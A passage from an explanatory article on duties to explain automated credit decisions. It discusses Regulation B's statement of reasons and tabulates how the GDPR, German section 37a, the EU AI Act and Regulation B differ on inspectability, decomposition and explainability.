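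This is a limited form of decomposition, because it ranks factors without measuring them and doesn't tell Ana what would have got her the loan. It serves her better than the GDPR in one respect, since the lender has to act without waiting for a detailed request or a lawsuit. Lenders must also keep applications and the information they used for 25 months after notifying a consumer, which gives regulators records to inspect.

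The duty to give specific reasons is in the Act itself, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau cannot abolish it by amending Regulation B. The amendments the Bureau proposed in November 2025 dealt mainly with discrimination claims and special lending programmes, and did not change the statement of reasons.

### The rules side by side

The table shows what each rule requires an organisation to provide. "Partly" means that the rule covers only some of what the requirement involves.

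| Rule | Who owes it to whom | When | Inspectability | Decomposition | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Organisation to the people whose data it uses | Around the time it collects or obtains the data | No | No | General logic only |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Organisation to a person who asks | Normally within a month; the logic only for automated decisions with serious effects | Partly: her data | Not expressly; German courts have yet to settle it | Yes |
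| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Organisation to the person it decided about | After an automated decision based on a contract or consent | No | No | No, but she can contest the decision before a human |
| GDPR, Article 58 | Organisation to the data protection authority | When the authority demands it | Yes, if the records exist | If the authority needs it | If the authority needs it |
| German Data Protection Act, section 37a | Producer of a score to the person scored | On request, since 20 November 2026 | Partly: data, criteria, scores and recipients, stored for a year | Partly: the strongest criteria | Partly: how informative the score is |
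| AI Act, Article 12 | Provider of a high-risk system, mainly for its users and authorities | From 2 December 2027 for credit systems | Partly: logs | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation using the system to the person affected | On request; starting date open to dispute | No | No | Partly: the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Regulation B | Lender to a refused applicant | Normally within 30 days of a completed application | Partly: records for regulators, kept for 25 months | Partly: principal factors without figures | Partly: reasons, but not what would have changed the result |
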